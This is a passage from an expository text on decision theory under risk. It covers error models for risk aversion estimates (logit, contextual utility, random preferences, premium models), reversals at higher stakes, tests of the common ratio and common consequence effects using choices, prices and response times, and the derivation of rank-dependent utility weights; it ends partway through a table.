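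Keffert and Schweizer propose a weaker requirement. The chance of choosing the safer gamble must rise with risk aversion, but only in pairs where the premium also rises with risk aversion. This still covers every choice between a gamble and a sure amount. With CRRA or CARA utility, it also covers pairs of two-payoff gambles with the same odds, where one gamble's payoffs are closer together. Most tasks used to measure risk aversion, including the Danish ones, are of these two kinds.

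Their own model puts the premium where the utility gap used to be:

$$P(Y \text{ over } X) = F(\lambda\,\pi)$$

It meets the weaker requirement by construction. In the Danish pair above, the premium for the safer gamble rises from 455 kroner at $r = 1$ to 702 at $r = 1.67$ and 944 at $r = 5$, even where the gap in certainty equivalents falls. With CARA utility the premium equals the gap in certainty equivalents, so the two models coincide.

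Keffert and Schweizer also prove that errors on certainty equivalents satisfy their requirement only if utility is CARA. Suppose one gamble pays 2 dollars more than another in every case. The premium is then 2 dollars at every level of risk aversion, so the gap in certainty equivalents would have to be 2 dollars as well, and only CARA utility guarantees that. Contextual utility fails the requirement too, though in their counterexample the failure is slight. The riskier gamble pays 2, 3, 8 or 10 with equal chances and the safer one pays 4 or 7. At precision 10, the chance of taking the safer gamble peaks at 93.5 per cent near $r = 5.5$ and then falls to 92.4 per cent.

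When there are more than two options, the premium model can predict that a person chooses a worse option more often than a better one. Suppose that a person with $r = 2$ can have a sure 4 dollars, equal chances of 1 or 10 dollars, or equal chances of 2 or 3 dollars. The first gamble has a certainty equivalent of 1.82 dollars and the second 2.40, so the person likes the first gamble least. But adding 1.42 dollars to each payoff makes the first gamble as good as the sure 4 dollars, while the second requires an extra 1.56. The model therefore predicts that the person chooses the first gamble more often than the second.

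Keffert and Schweizer also criticise random preference models. If we lower the worst payoff of the safer gamble in our example from 1 dollar to 99 cents, everyone with $r$ above about 2.9 prefers the coin toss. A random preference model with a typical $r$ of 5 and precision 3 then predicts that people take the coin toss 99.8 per cent of the time, where before it predicted that they almost never would. Changing an unlikely payoff by one cent surely doesn't change behaviour that much.

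### Refitting the Danish data person by person

Keffert and Schweizer estimated a separate $r$ for each of the 253 Danish adults under five models: the ordinary logit, errors on certainty equivalents, contextual utility, random preferences and their own premium model. They fitted each model twice, once with the same precision and rate of slips for everybody and once with a separate precision and rate of slips for each person.

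For each of the four models other than the ordinary logit, the estimates with common and individual precision differed by less than 0.2 for at least 199 of the 253 people. For the logit, they differed by more than 0.2 for 164 people. With a common precision, all the logit's estimates fell between −1 and 1. With individual precision, they agreed well with those of the other models.

This supports the argument of Barseghyan and colleagues. Keffert and Schweizer conclude that of the ten versions, only the logit with a common precision should be avoided. None of the others clearly fitted best. The results cover a limited range because the Danish tasks can distinguish between people only if their $r$ is between about −1.8 and 2.2. Outside that range, an estimate depends on the shape of the error distribution.

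Errors on certainty equivalents also caused a problem that these averages don't show. One participant answered three blocks of questions very cautiously and the fourth less so. With a common precision, the premium and random preference models gave estimates of this person's $r$ near 1. The certainty-equivalent model's likelihood also peaked there, but it had a higher peak at 3.23, where the model's predictions had started to reverse.

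### Anne, Bob and larger stakes

Giving each person their own precision makes the estimates of $r$ sensible, but the fitted logit can still make perverse predictions. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (Sung and Wincelberg, 2026) shows this with two people, Anne and Bob. Anne has $r = 0.8$ and a normally distributed error with variance 0.5. Bob has $r = 0.3$ and an error with variance 1. Because Anne is more risk-averse and more precise, we would expect her to choose the safe option more often whatever the stakes. The last row of the table extends the paper's calculation.

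| Safe option | Risky option (even chances) | Anne takes the safe option | Bob takes the safe option |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | $4 or $12 | 60% | 57% |
| $24 | $12 or $36 | 62% | 65% |
| $80 | $40 or $120 | 65% | 81% |

Tripling the stakes multiplies Anne's utility gap by $3^{0.2}$, or 1.25, and Bob's by $3^{0.7}$, or 2.16. Their errors stay the same size, so Bob's consistency rises much faster than Anne's and exceeds hers once the stakes are about twice the original.

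The same thing happens for any two people with CRRA utility. If Anne's risk aversion is $a$ and Bob's is a smaller number $b$, multiplying the payoffs by $k$ gives

$$\frac{\text{Bob's utility gap}}{\text{Anne's utility gap}} = C\,k^{\,a-b}$$

where $C$ depends on the gambles but not on $k$. The ratio grows without limit as the stakes rise. Whatever advantage in precision Anne has, it is a fixed number, so at some level of stakes Bob becomes the one who plays safe more often. With CARA utility, adding a large enough sum to every payoff has the same effect.

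Sung and Wincelberg prove that estimating the whole shape of each person's error distribution doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose we replace the risky option with a lottery that gives a small chance of the risky option and otherwise gives the safe one. This shrinks Anne's and Bob's utility gaps between the options by the same factor, so the ratio of their gaps doesn't change. When the gaps are very small, any smooth error distribution makes the choice probability rise in a straight line from one half, and only the slope of that line matters. Anne's and Bob's slopes are again fixed, so large enough stakes overcome the difference between them.

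### Errors that depend on the menu

Suppose next that the size of the error can also vary with the options. Then

$$P(S \text{ over } R) = F\left(\frac{EU(S) - EU(R)}{\sigma(S,R)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ can be different for every person and every pair. If $\sigma$ can be any positive number at all, the model implies only that people choose their preferred option more than half the time. Sung and Wincelberg therefore require continuity, meaning that nearly identical pairs have nearly identical errors. With CRRA or CARA utility, reversals then occur for every choice of $\sigma$.

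The proof starts from two options with identical payoffs and odds. It then gives each a small chance of being replaced, one by a safe gamble and the other by a riskier one. Because $\sigma$ is continuous, each person's $\sigma$ approaches its value for the identical options as this chance shrinks, so the ratio of Anne's $\sigma$ to Bob's is nearly fixed. The ratio of their utility gaps doesn't depend on the chance, and we can make it as large as we like by choosing suitable gambles.

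The same result applies to errors on certainty equivalents. A gap in certainty equivalents equals the gap in expected utility divided by a number that changes smoothly with the gambles, and we can treat that number as part of $\sigma$. Sung and Wincelberg construct errors that shrink at higher stakes by exactly enough to leave each person's choice probabilities unchanged, but reversals still appear in other pairs.

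The theorem doesn't cover contextual utility because the error in contextual utility isn't continuous. Adding a one-in-a-million chance of a huge prize barely changes a gamble, but it makes the range of utilities jump. Contextual utility still produces reversals in the gambles with the shared 1-dollar payoff. A model in which each person has, in every choice, the same chance of choosing the option they like less is also discontinuous. It avoids reversals if more risk-averse people make fewer mistakes, but it ignores the strength of preferences.

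### Utility functions that pass

Since no continuous error can rescue CRRA and CARA utility, Sung and Wincelberg ask which utility functions an error can rescue. Their test uses the second derivatives of the two people's utility functions. Reversals are unavoidable exactly when

$$\frac{u_B''(x)}{u_A''(x)}$$

has no upper limit as $x$ varies, where $A$ is the more risk-averse person. The reason is that for a small gamble around $x$ dollars, the utility gap between the average payoff and the gamble is about half the variance times $-u''(x)$. The ratio of second derivatives is therefore the ratio of the two people's gaps. For Anne and Bob it is $0.375\sqrt{x}$, which exceeds Bob's error relative to Anne's (1.41, in standard deviations) once $x$ is above about 14 dollars. If the ratio has a ceiling, on the other hand, Anne chooses the safer gamble at least as often in every mean-preserving spread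 as long as her precision exceeds Bob's by that factor.

One family that passes the test gives everyone the same curvature parameter but lets starting wealth differ. An example is $u(x) = -1/(w+x)$, where a person with a smaller $w$ is more risk-averse. Here the ratio of second derivatives never exceeds 1. This example belongs to the equicautious HARA class, which finance theorists have used since the 1960s. Another family mixes two fixed utility functions, such as CRRA with $r = 0.5$ and CRRA with $r = 2$, and lets people differ in the weight on the more cautious one. More general versions of CRRA and CARA that economists often use, including expo-power utility, fail the test.

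Passing the test shows that some errors avoid reversals, but an analyst can still choose errors that don't. Suppose that one person puts a weight of 0.6 on the function with $r = 2$ and another puts 0.2 on it, and that both have a precision of 1. When they choose between a sure 10 dollars and even chances of 4 or 16, the first person, who is more cautious, takes the sure money 54 per cent of the time and the second takes it 57 per cent of the time. Doubling the first person's precision raises the 54 per cent to 58 and, by the theorem, puts the two in the right order for every mean-preserving spread. An analyst who estimates one precision for the whole sample would still get reversals with these utility functions.

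Sung and Wincelberg extend the result to menus with more than two options, where they also find a weakness in the argument for random preferences. In one of their menus, the less risk-averse person always takes a moderately risky gamble, while the more risk-averse person sometimes takes a nearly sure amount and, equally often, a more spread-out gamble. The more risk-averse person's payoffs are more variable overall, even though every draw of their tastes is risk-averse.

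### Where the two sides disagree

Sung and Wincelberg count a reversal in any mean-preserving spread as a failure, because the more cautious person ends up bearing more risk. Keffert and Schweizer excuse reversals in pairs where the premium falls as risk aversion rises. The two positions conflict on the pair with the shared 1-dollar payoff. A person with $r = 3$ would accept the coin toss in that pair for less than a cent, so excusing a model that predicts nearly even odds seems reasonable.

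Anne and Bob, however, choose between a gamble and a sure amount, and Keffert and Schweizer want the model to put people in the right order there too. The ordinary logit fails by either standard, but adding the errors to certainty equivalents works for these choices. With a precision of 1 per dollar, Anne takes the sure 8 dollars 70 per cent of the time and Bob 58 per cent. At triple the stakes, the figures are 93 and 72 per cent. Sung and Wincelberg are right that certainty equivalents can't remove every reversal, but the remaining ones occur in choices between two gambles.

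The apparent conflict with Conte and Hey arises mostly because they address a different question. They refit the model whenever the scale of the payoffs changes, so precision can adjust to the new scale. Sung and Wincelberg keep the fitted precision and predict choices at new stakes. An analyst can therefore obtain a sensible $r$ for each person from one experiment and still make bad forecasts at new stakes with the same fitted model. Keffert and Schweizer's re-estimation is relevant only to estimating $r$, since all of the Danish gambles involved similar sums.

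The stakes at which the forecasts go wrong depend on the people. If Anne's error variance were 0.05 instead of 0.5, Bob would overtake her only at about twenty times the original stakes, which is beyond the range of many experiments but well within that of insurance or pensions. Sung and Wincelberg also cite some evidence against the predicted reversals, from an experiment by Bruner (2017) in which more risk-averse people chose mean-preserving spreads less often.

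## Do people break expected utility, or are their choices only noisy?

The repairs to the logit model mostly kept expected utility as the value of a gamble and changed the randomness around it. Many economists think that expected utility itself is wrong. Their main evidence comes from experiments in which people choose between two gambles, then choose again after the experimenter changes both gambles in a way that, under expected utility, should not affect which one they prefer. Additive noise also changes choices in these experiments, so we need to know how much of the evidence noise alone could produce.

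### Two problems from Allais

The French economist Maurice Allais published the two standard problems in 1953. In a common ratio problem, people choose between two options, then choose again after the experimenter multiplies both options' chances of winning by the same factor. In Allais's version, which Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2023) describe in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, the first choice is between a sure 100 million francs and a 98 per cent chance of 500 million, and the second is between a 1 per cent chance of 100 million and a 0.98 per cent chance of 500 million.

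The best-known example of the common ratio effect comes from the 1979 paper in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced prospect theory. When people chose between a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, 80 per cent took the sure 3,000. When both chances were divided by four, leaving a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 or a 20 per cent chance of 4,000, 65 per cent chose the chance of 4,000.

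No utility function allows one person to make both of these choices. If we set the utility of nothing to zero, taking the sure money implies

$$u(3000) > 0.8\,u(4000)$$

and going for 4,000 in the scaled choice implies $0.20\,u(4000) > 0.25\,u(3000)$. Multiplying that by four gives $0.8\,u(4000) > u(3000)$, which is the opposite. Economists call this switch towards the gamble the common ratio effect, and the opposite switch the reverse common ratio effect.

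In Allais's other problem, the common consequence problem, people first choose between a sure 1 million and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of 1 million, a 10 per cent chance of 5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Then they choose between an 11 per cent chance of 1 million and a 10 per cent chance of 5 million. Both options in the first choice include an 89 per cent chance of 1 million, and replacing that with an 89 per cent chance of nothing produces the second choice. Under expected utility the shared part cancels, so both choices depend only on whether $0.11\,u(1\text{M})$ exceeds $0.10\,u(5\text{M})$. People who choose the sure million and then the 10 per cent chance of 5 million contradict the theory. Prospect theory explains both patterns by giving certainty more weight than a high probability.

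### What noise can do by itself

As we saw with scaled-down gambles, dividing both chances by four has the same effect on a logit model as dividing the precision by four. If 80 per cent of choices go to the sure 3,000, the odds are four to one and their logarithm is 1.39. In the scaled choice, the share taking the 3,000-dollar prize is then

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.39/4}} = 0.59$$

The share falls by 21 points even though nobody's preferences break an axiom. The economist Graham Loomes warned about this in 2005. Noise can also produce the reverse effect. If most people prefer the gamble and 20 per cent take the sure prize, that share rises to 41 per cent in the scaled choice.

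A researcher who checks only whether the two shares are equal will therefore often reject expected utility when it is true. Echenique and Tserenjigmid call this check the weak paired choice test. By this test, 79 per cent of the 143 earlier experiments that Blavatskyy and colleagues collected show the common ratio effect.

In Kahneman and Tversky's data, however, the share taking the 3,000-dollar prize fell to 35 per cent. Additive noise can't explain such a reversal in one person, because someone who prefers the sure 3,000 still prefers the 3,000 option in the scaled choice. The utility gap is smaller, but their chance of choosing that option stays above one half.

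When people have different tastes, the majority choice can switch even though everyone maximises expected utility apart from the noise. Suppose that the utility gap in favour of the sure prize is 2 for 60 per cent of people and −8 for the other 40 per cent. At precision 1, 88 per cent of the first group and almost nobody in the second take the sure prize, which makes 53 per cent overall. Cutting both chances of winning to a tenth of their original values shrinks the gaps to 0.2 and −0.8. Then 55 per cent of the first group and 31 per cent of the second choose that prize, which makes 45 per cent overall.

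If errors are logit and each person's errors are the same size in both choices, differences in people's tastes and precisions could lower the share taking the 3,000 from 80 per cent in Kahneman and Tversky's original choice to 56 per cent in the scaled one, but no lower. The mix that produces this drop has 12 per cent of people who never take the sure 3,000 and 88 per cent who take it 91 per cent of the time.

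McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, allow much more general errors, assuming only that each person picks the option they prefer at least half the time. We can use the formulas in their appendix to work out the lowest share that remains consistent with expected utility when 80 per cent take the sure 3,000.

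| Assumption about errors | Lowest share taking the 3,000-dollar prize in the scaled choice |
|---|---|
| Random preferences and no other errors | 80% |
| Logit errors, everyone alike | 59% |
| Logit errors, people differ in any way | 56% |
| Any errors that affect the scaled choice at least as much as the original | 40% |
| Any errors at all | 30% |

The observed 35 per cent rules out the first three rows. It is also below the 40 per cent in the fourth, but only 95 people answered each question, so the five-point gap could be chance. Even 40 per cent requires an odd population, in which four-fifths of people always take the sure 3,000 but pick either option with equal probability in the scaled choice, while the other fifth never make a mistake.

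The 30 per cent in the last row requires an even stranger pattern of errors. The 60 per cent of people who prefer the sure 3,000 would always choose it in the original choice but toss a coin in the scaled one. The other 40 per cent, who prefer the gamble, would toss a coin in the original choice but always choose the gamble in the scaled one. Each group would have to be confused only by the choice that the other group finds clear.

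### Asking for prices instead of choices

McGranaghan and colleagues' remedy is to ask people for valuations. In one task, a participant states the sure amount that is as good as, for example, an 80 per cent chance of 30 dollars. The paired task scales both chances down by the same factor, so the participant might state the prize for which a 20 per cent chance is as good as a 16 per cent chance of 30 dollars. Under expected utility, the two amounts are equal. A higher amount in the scaled task means that the 30-dollar gamble is more attractive when the chances are small, as the common ratio effect implies.

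Noise affects stated prices differently from choices. In a choice between two options, an error can only move someone away from the option they prefer, so larger errors bring their chance of choosing it closer to one half. A stated price can be too high or too low, so errors may cancel out across many people.

The 900 online participants valued gambles with winning chances of 10, 20, 50, 80 and 90 per cent, and each person saw them scaled by a factor of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. The scaled price was higher in three of the 15 resulting pairs of average prices, by no more than a dollar, and lower in the other 12, by up to 2.05 dollars. A standard version of prospect theory, fitted to the same people's valuations of the unscaled gambles, predicted a higher scaled price in all 15 pairs, by between 3.15 and 8.63 dollars.

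In a second set of tasks, participants were given the smaller prize and stated how large the bigger prize would have to be. Of the 30 comparisons across both sets, 5 had significantly more people leaning towards the common ratio effect than against it, 11 had significantly more leaning against it, and 14 showed no significant difference. According to the abstract, there is "no evidence of a systematic" common ratio preference.

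The study's 30 comparisons, though, are better evidence that the effect is limited to some winning chances and scaling factors than that it doesn't exist. All five that favour the effect have winning chances of at least 50 per cent and scaling factors of 0.2 or 0.4, close to Kahneman and Tversky's 0.8 and 0.25. Seven of the 11 that go the other way have winning chances of 10 or 20 per cent.

The same people also made ordinary choices, which support the same conclusion. When participants chose between a sure 20 dollars and an 80 per cent chance of 30, 65 per cent took the 20 dollars. When both chances were cut to a fifth, only 41 per cent chose the option with the 20 dollar prize. For a sure 4 dollars against a 20 per cent chance of 30, the same cut instead raised the share choosing the 4 dollar option from 39 to 59 per cent.

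The choices also show signs of noise. Raising the sure amount makes more people choose it, and noise can shrink a larger majority by more. In the pairs with a 90 per cent winning chance and a scaling factor of 0.2, as the sure amount rose from 10 dollars to 14, 18 and 22, the share showing the common ratio effect minus the share showing its reverse rose from 2.5 points to 6, 10 and 28. This pattern doesn't fit a model in which people differ in their tastes but make no errors. McGranaghan and colleagues show that, if tastes are spread symmetrically, the difference in such a model depends only on how far the sure amount is from the typical valuation, not on whether it is above or below.

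### Can prices mislead too?

The valuation method also needs assumptions, which Echenique and Tserenjigmid think are too strong. One way to use the prices is to compare their averages, which works if errors add to the price in dollars and average zero. If the errors affect utility, as in a logit model, the averages can differ even for someone who maximises expected utility.

If a person's utility is the square root of the payoff, an 80 per cent chance of 30 dollars has an expected utility of 4.38, the same as a sure 19.20 dollars. If an error raises or lowers this utility by 0.4 with equal probability, the stated price is 22.87 or 15.85 dollars, and averages 19.36. When both chances are multiplied by 0.4, to 32 and 40 per cent, the utilities shrink but the error does not. The error now moves the answer by $0.4/0.4 = 1$ on the original scale, so the price is 28.96 or 11.44 dollars and averages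 20.20. This higher average makes the person appear to have a small common ratio preference, but it comes entirely from the error.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that with enough risk aversion and the right size of errors, an expected-utility maximiser can produce any pair of average prices. But if utility is concave, errors of equal size push the result towards the common ratio effect, as the 2024 appendix also shows, so they can't explain why the 2024 study didn't find a general effect. To hide a common ratio effect, errors would have to be much smaller in the scaled task, which is probably the harder one.

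The other way to use the prices is to count how many people give a higher price in each task. This avoids the problem with averages, since curved utility doesn't change which price is higher, but it requires the two errors to have a symmetric joint distribution. Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that counting can fail when each error is symmetric only on its own. For example, the error in the original task could range evenly from −5 to 5 and the error in the scaled task from −4 to 4, paired so that the original error is usually slightly higher and occasionally far lower. The original price is then higher 90 per cent of the time. It is hard to see why people's errors would pair up like this. Echenique and Tserenjigmid also show that counting can fail with independent errors, for example when people misperceive the chances by a random amount, which is more plausible.

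There are more practical reasons to be careful with prices. Participants gave their answers on a list running from 0 to 30 dollars, and some researchers think such lists draw answers towards the middle. The average price for a 10 per cent chance of 30 dollars was between 6.76 and 8.86 dollars, depending on the group, although the gamble's expected value is 3 dollars. The two tasks in a pair use the same list, so this distortion may cancel when we compare them. A person's common ratio preference in one kind of valuation is also a poor guide to their preference in the other, with correlations between −0.02 and 0.29 across the 15 pairs.

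Schneider and Shor (2016), in *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks*, asked people to choose between options, price the same options, and rate how happy each would make them. None of the 158 respondents showed the Allais pattern in all three tasks. If people use different mental processes to choose and to price, studying prices cannot establish how they choose.

### Counting majorities

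Echenique and Tserenjigmid propose to keep using choices but apply a stricter test. Their strong paired choice test rejects expected utility only if the majority switches, meaning that at least half the people take the sure prize in the original choice and fewer than half take the smaller prize in the scaled one. A single expected utility maximizer whose choices have additive noise of any size passes the test, and the same holds in many models where the errors are correlated or grow with the difficulty of the choice. Under random preferences the two shares are equal, so the test is valid there too.

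By this standard, 59 of the 143 earlier experiments (41 per cent) show the common ratio effect and 10 (7 per cent) show its reverse. Under the weak test, 113 counted as showing the effect. In the 2024 choice data, both figures are 10 per cent.

The test treats a group as if it were one noisy person. Echenique and Tserenjigmid acknowledge this fairly openly, writing that choice shares from a group are useful only as far as its members have some preferences in common. The 60 and 40 per cent group fails the test, although everyone in it maximises expected utility. With logit errors and chances divided by four, a mix of tastes can turn a majority into a minority only if the majority starts below 71 per cent. Kahneman and Tversky's majority started at 80 per cent, too high for such a mix to reverse. A mix may explain many of the other results, since the average share taking the safer option across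 the 143 experiments fell from 67 per cent to 48. That is just within the largest fall a mix could produce if every experiment had divided the chances by four.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that a test allowing errors of any kind can hardly reject anything. They simulated groups of 100 people with prospect theory preferences that clearly violate expected utility. The most permissive test, used for the last row of the table above, rejected expected utility in 3 of 10,000 simulated experiments, while the majority test rejected it in 9,727. The comparison somewhat favors the majority test, because all the simulated people had the same preferences, which is the case that test was designed for.

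They also explain why the majority switched in so few of the 2024 choices. Using one set of prospect theory preferences, they tried every combination of whole-dollar prizes up to 10 dollars, winning chances from 0.1 to 0.9 and scaling factors from 0.1 to 0.9. Only 383 of the 3,645 combinations, or 10.5 per cent, produced a switch, and in all of them the sure amount was within 20 per cent of the gamble's average payoff. When the sure amount is much better or much worse than the gamble, people choose the same way both times under either theory. The 2024 study varied the sure amount widely, so its rate of 10 per cent is about what this version of prospect theory predicts. The theory does not explain why the reverse effect was equally common.

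### What response times add

A third approach asks each person the same question many times, which avoids both prices and group averages. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, had 115 students at the University of Zurich make 18 choices 11 times each and timed every answer. One common ratio problem paired a choice between a sure 16 francs and an 80 per cent chance of 21 with a choice between a 25 per cent chance of 16 and a 20 per cent chance of 21. Across the 12 choices in the common ratio and common consequence problems, people gave the same answer all 11 times in only 42 per cent of cases.

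The method relies on the fact that people decide faster when one option looks much better than the other. A quick answer is a sign of a large momentary gap in value, and a slow answer is a sign of a small one. Let $p(x)$ be the share of a person's answers that went to option $x$, and $F_x(t)$ the share of those answers that took no longer than $t$ seconds. The person has a revealed preference for $x$ over $y$ if

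$$p(x)\,F_x(t) \;\geq\; p(y)\,F_y(t) \quad \text{for every } t$$

and the inequality is strict for some $t$. In words, whatever time limit we set, at least as many answers within it went to $x$ as to $y$. The momentary gaps then favour $x$ on average. If the errors average zero, the lasting part of the gap must favour $x$ as well, whatever the shape of the errors or the utility function.

The method is inconclusive when the condition fails. One participant chose the riskier option in 6 of the 11 scaled choices. Counting majorities would have classed this as a common ratio effect, but the response times did not support a preference either way. The condition held in 89 per cent of cases. The table covers only people whose preferences the method revealed in both halves of a problem, between 84 and 97 per row.

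| Problem | Prefer the riskier option to the sure one | Prefer the riskier option when neither is sure |
|---|---|---|
| Common ratio, first set | 9% | 61% |
| Common ratio, second set | 12% | 65% |
| Common ratio, third set | 14% | 52% |
| Common consequence, first set | 37% | 52% |
| Common consequence, second set | 33% | 31% |
| Common consequence, third set | 34% | 53% |

The common ratio effect is large in all three sets. The common consequence effect is smaller and is absent from the second set. Because the method determines each person's preference separately, a mix of different tastes can't produce these results, which makes them the strongest evidence that the common ratio effect is more than noise.

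The method assumes that errors average zero, so if small probabilities confuse people in a way that systematically favours the larger prize, it will count that confusion as a preference. The worked example uses the same probabilities as Kahneman and Tversky's problem, so it provides little evidence about quite different gambles.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also criticise the assumption of symmetric errors behind the 2024 price counts. Symmetric errors should always satisfy the response-time condition, but it failed in about a tenth of the Zurich cases, and in 23 to 43 per cent of cases in three other data sets. With only 11 answers, some failures must be due to chance, but 43 per cent seems too many for chance alone.

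### Away from the classic numbers

Much of this research uses the probabilities chosen by Kahneman and Tversky or by Allais. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) found that 48 of 143 common ratio experiments used Kahneman and Tversky's exact probabilities, and 34 of 81 common consequence experiments used Allais's. At those probabilities, the common ratio effect was 30 percentage points more common than its reverse, and the common consequence effect was 17 points more common than its reverse. At other probabilities, the common ratio gap fell to 19 points, and the reverse common consequence effect was 3 points more common than the effect itself.

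The 2026 study covers much more ground, with 2,102 online participants and 20 combinations of winning chance and scaling factor. It also connects the two problems through a third choice. One example uses these options:

- a sure 27 dollars, or a 90 per cent chance of 35
- a sure 27 dollars, or a 90 per cent chance of 27 with a 9 per cent chance of 35
- a 10 per cent chance of 27 dollars, or a 9 per cent chance of 35

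The first and last choices form a common ratio problem, and the middle and last form a common consequence problem. The riskier option in the middle choice is a mixture that gives a nine-in-ten chance of the sure 27 dollars and a one-in-ten chance of playing the gamble on 35. An expected-utility maximiser who prefers the sure amount to the gamble also prefers it to any mixture of the two, so they should choose the safer option all three times.

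For each choice, participants stated how large the bigger prize had to be to make the two options equally good. The classic common ratio and common consequence effects both appeared with high winning chances (80 or 90 per cent) and small scaling factors (0.1 to 0.3). The common ratio effect shrank as the scaling factor rose and was gone at 0.5 and 0.8. The common consequence effect shrank as the winning chance fell, and it clearly reversed at low winning chances.

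For example, in one task with a 30 per cent winning chance, people chose between a sure 9 dollars and a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of 9 dollars and a 3 per cent chance of a top prize. In the partner task, they chose between a 10 per cent chance of 9 dollars and a 3 per cent chance of the top prize. People tended to take the riskier option for a lower top prize in the first task than in the second. In most of the combinations, they also preferred the sure amount mixed with a little of the gamble to either one alone.

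For small winning chances and scaling factors, three patterns occurred together: a common ratio effect, a reverse common consequence effect and a liking for mixtures. McGranaghan and colleagues compared this result with the predictions of prospect theory in its original and cumulative forms, a model of loss aversion and two models of disappointment aversion, including the one by Gul that Lin studied. None can produce all three patterns together at any value of its main parameter. Most also predict the classic common ratio and common consequence effects at all winning chances and scaling factors, but the data do not fit this prediction.

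This study used prices as its main measure, so the earlier doubts about prices apply. But the participants also made ordinary choices, which showed the same patterns. In these choices, half of the big prizes were set to favour the safer option and half the riskier one, so that the bias from noise would roughly cancel. The patterns describe average behaviour better than individual behaviour. Of the 27 possible combinations of the three attitudes, the most common, described above, accounted for 15 per cent of observations. McGranaghan and colleagues estimate that about half of the variation in stated prices is noise.

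In one newly proposed model, people trade off the total chance of winning something against how good the winnings would be. It fits the three patterns, but it was built after the data were seen, so it still needs a test on new gambles.

### How much of the case survives

The evidence against expected utility holds up for the chances Kahneman and Tversky used. In 48 experiments with those chances, the share taking the safer option fell by 30 points on average when the chances were divided by four. If logit errors are the same size in both choices, no mix of expected-utility maximisers can produce a fall of more than 27 points. With normal errors the limit is 29. Getting near either limit requires nearly everyone to take the sure prize about 95 per cent of the time, well above the 80 per cent in Kahneman and Tversky's data. Larger errors in the scaled choice could close the gap, but they could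 not easily explain the Zurich results.

The case is much weaker as a general claim about choice under risk. Roughly half of the experiments that show the common ratio effect under the weak test don't show it when we require the majority choice to switch. In the 2024 choices, which covered a wider range of gambles, the reverse effect is about as common as the common ratio effect. For decades economists have also required any rival to expected utility to reproduce the two classic effects, usually at every winning chance and scaling factor. A theory that reproduces them at the classic numbers can still predict badly at others. An insurer or lottery designer who works with a 1 per cent chance of a large loss or prize has little reason to assume that a theory fitted to a choice between a sure 3,000 dollars and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000 will describe customers better than expected utility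 does.

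## How do decision weights change the value of a gamble?

In expected utility, raising the chance of a prize from 10 to 11 per cent adds as much value as raising it from 99 to 100 per cent. Most people care far more about the second change. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, list this among five findings that any descriptive theory of choice must explain. A simple response is to use a probability weighting function $w$, which converts a stated probability into a measure of its influence. The function rises from $w(0)=0$ to $w(1)=1$ and need not be a straight line. An outcome's decision weight is the number that multiplies its utility.

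### Why separate weights fail

The obvious way to use $w$ is to apply it to each probability in turn:

$$V = \sum_i w(p_i)\,u(x_i)$$

Psychologists proposed rules of this kind from the late 1940s on, and Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 version of prospect theory used a similar one. Such a rule can rank a dominated gamble above the one that dominates it. Suppose utility equals dollars, and $w(0.1) = 0.186$ and $w(0.2) = 0.261$, from a function that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to experimental data. A 20 per cent chance of 100 dollars is then worth 26.1. If half of the winning tickets pay only 45 dollars, the gamble becomes a 10 per cent chance of 100 and a 10 per cent chance of 45. Although this gamble is worse, its value rises to $0.186 \times 145 = 27.0$.

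Wakker (1989), in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, explains the failure by gradually raising one prize until it equals another. As the 45 dollar prize rises towards 100 dollars, the gamble's value climbs towards 37.3. When the two prizes become equal, the value drops to 26.1, because two 10 per cent chances have merged into one 20 per cent chance, whose weight is less than the sum of their separate weights. Any curved $w$ has this problem somewhere, since $w(p+q)$ must differ from $w(p)+w(q)$ for some $p$ and $q$.

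The 1979 theory avoided this problem by assuming that people discard plainly dominated options before they value the rest. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 doesn't solve it. With rescaled weights, a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 100 dollars and a 10 per cent chance of 70 dollars is worth 32.3, while a 20 per cent chance of 100 dollars is worth only 30.0, even though it is the better gamble.

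Diecidue and Wakker (2001), in *On the Intuition of Rank-Dependent Utility*, prove that if each weight depends only on the outcome's own probability, and the weights add up to 1, we are back at expected utility. The reason takes two lines. Compare a gamble whose outcomes have probabilities $p$, $q$ and $1-p-q$ with one that merges the first two:

$$w(p)+w(q)+w(1-p-q)=1, \qquad w(p+q)+w(1-p-q)=1$$

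Subtracting gives $w(p+q)=w(p)+w(q)$, and the only increasing function that satisfies this for all probabilities, with $w(1)=1$, is $w(p)=p$.

### Ranking the outcomes first

The economist John Quiggin proposed a solution in 1982. David Schmeidler's version, published in 1989, covers gambles with unknown odds. In both, an outcome's weight depends on its probability and on its rank among the outcomes.

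Diecidue and Wakker illustrate this with a pessimist who faces equal chances of 30, 20 and 10. The pessimist pays most attention to the worst outcome and might give 10 a weight of one-half, 20 one-third and 30 one-sixth. If the 20 becomes 0, the 10 is no longer the worst outcome, so the pessimist pays less attention to it, although its probability and size haven't changed.

To turn this into a formula, list the outcomes from best to worst and let $w(p)$ be the weight of an outcome with probability $p$ when it is the best one. The best outcome then has weight $w(p_1)$. For the second, imagine replacing the top two outcomes with a single prize. That prize would be the best outcome and have probability $p_1+p_2$, so its weight would be $w(p_1+p_2)$. The outcomes below keep their probabilities and ranks, so their weights stay the same. Since all weights add up to 1, the top two must have shared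 $w(p_1+p_2)$ between them before the merger. The second outcome's weight is whatever the first leaves over, and the same argument works all the way down:

$$\pi_i = w(p_1+\dots+p_i) - w(p_1+\dots+p_{i-1}), \qquad RDU = \sum_i \pi_i\,u(x_i)$$

Economists call this rank-dependent utility. The table applies it to a gamble on 100, 50 or 0 dollars.

| Payoff | Probability | Chance of this payoff or better | $w$ of that chance | Decision weight |
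|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.186 | 0.186 |
| 50 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.370 | 0.184 |
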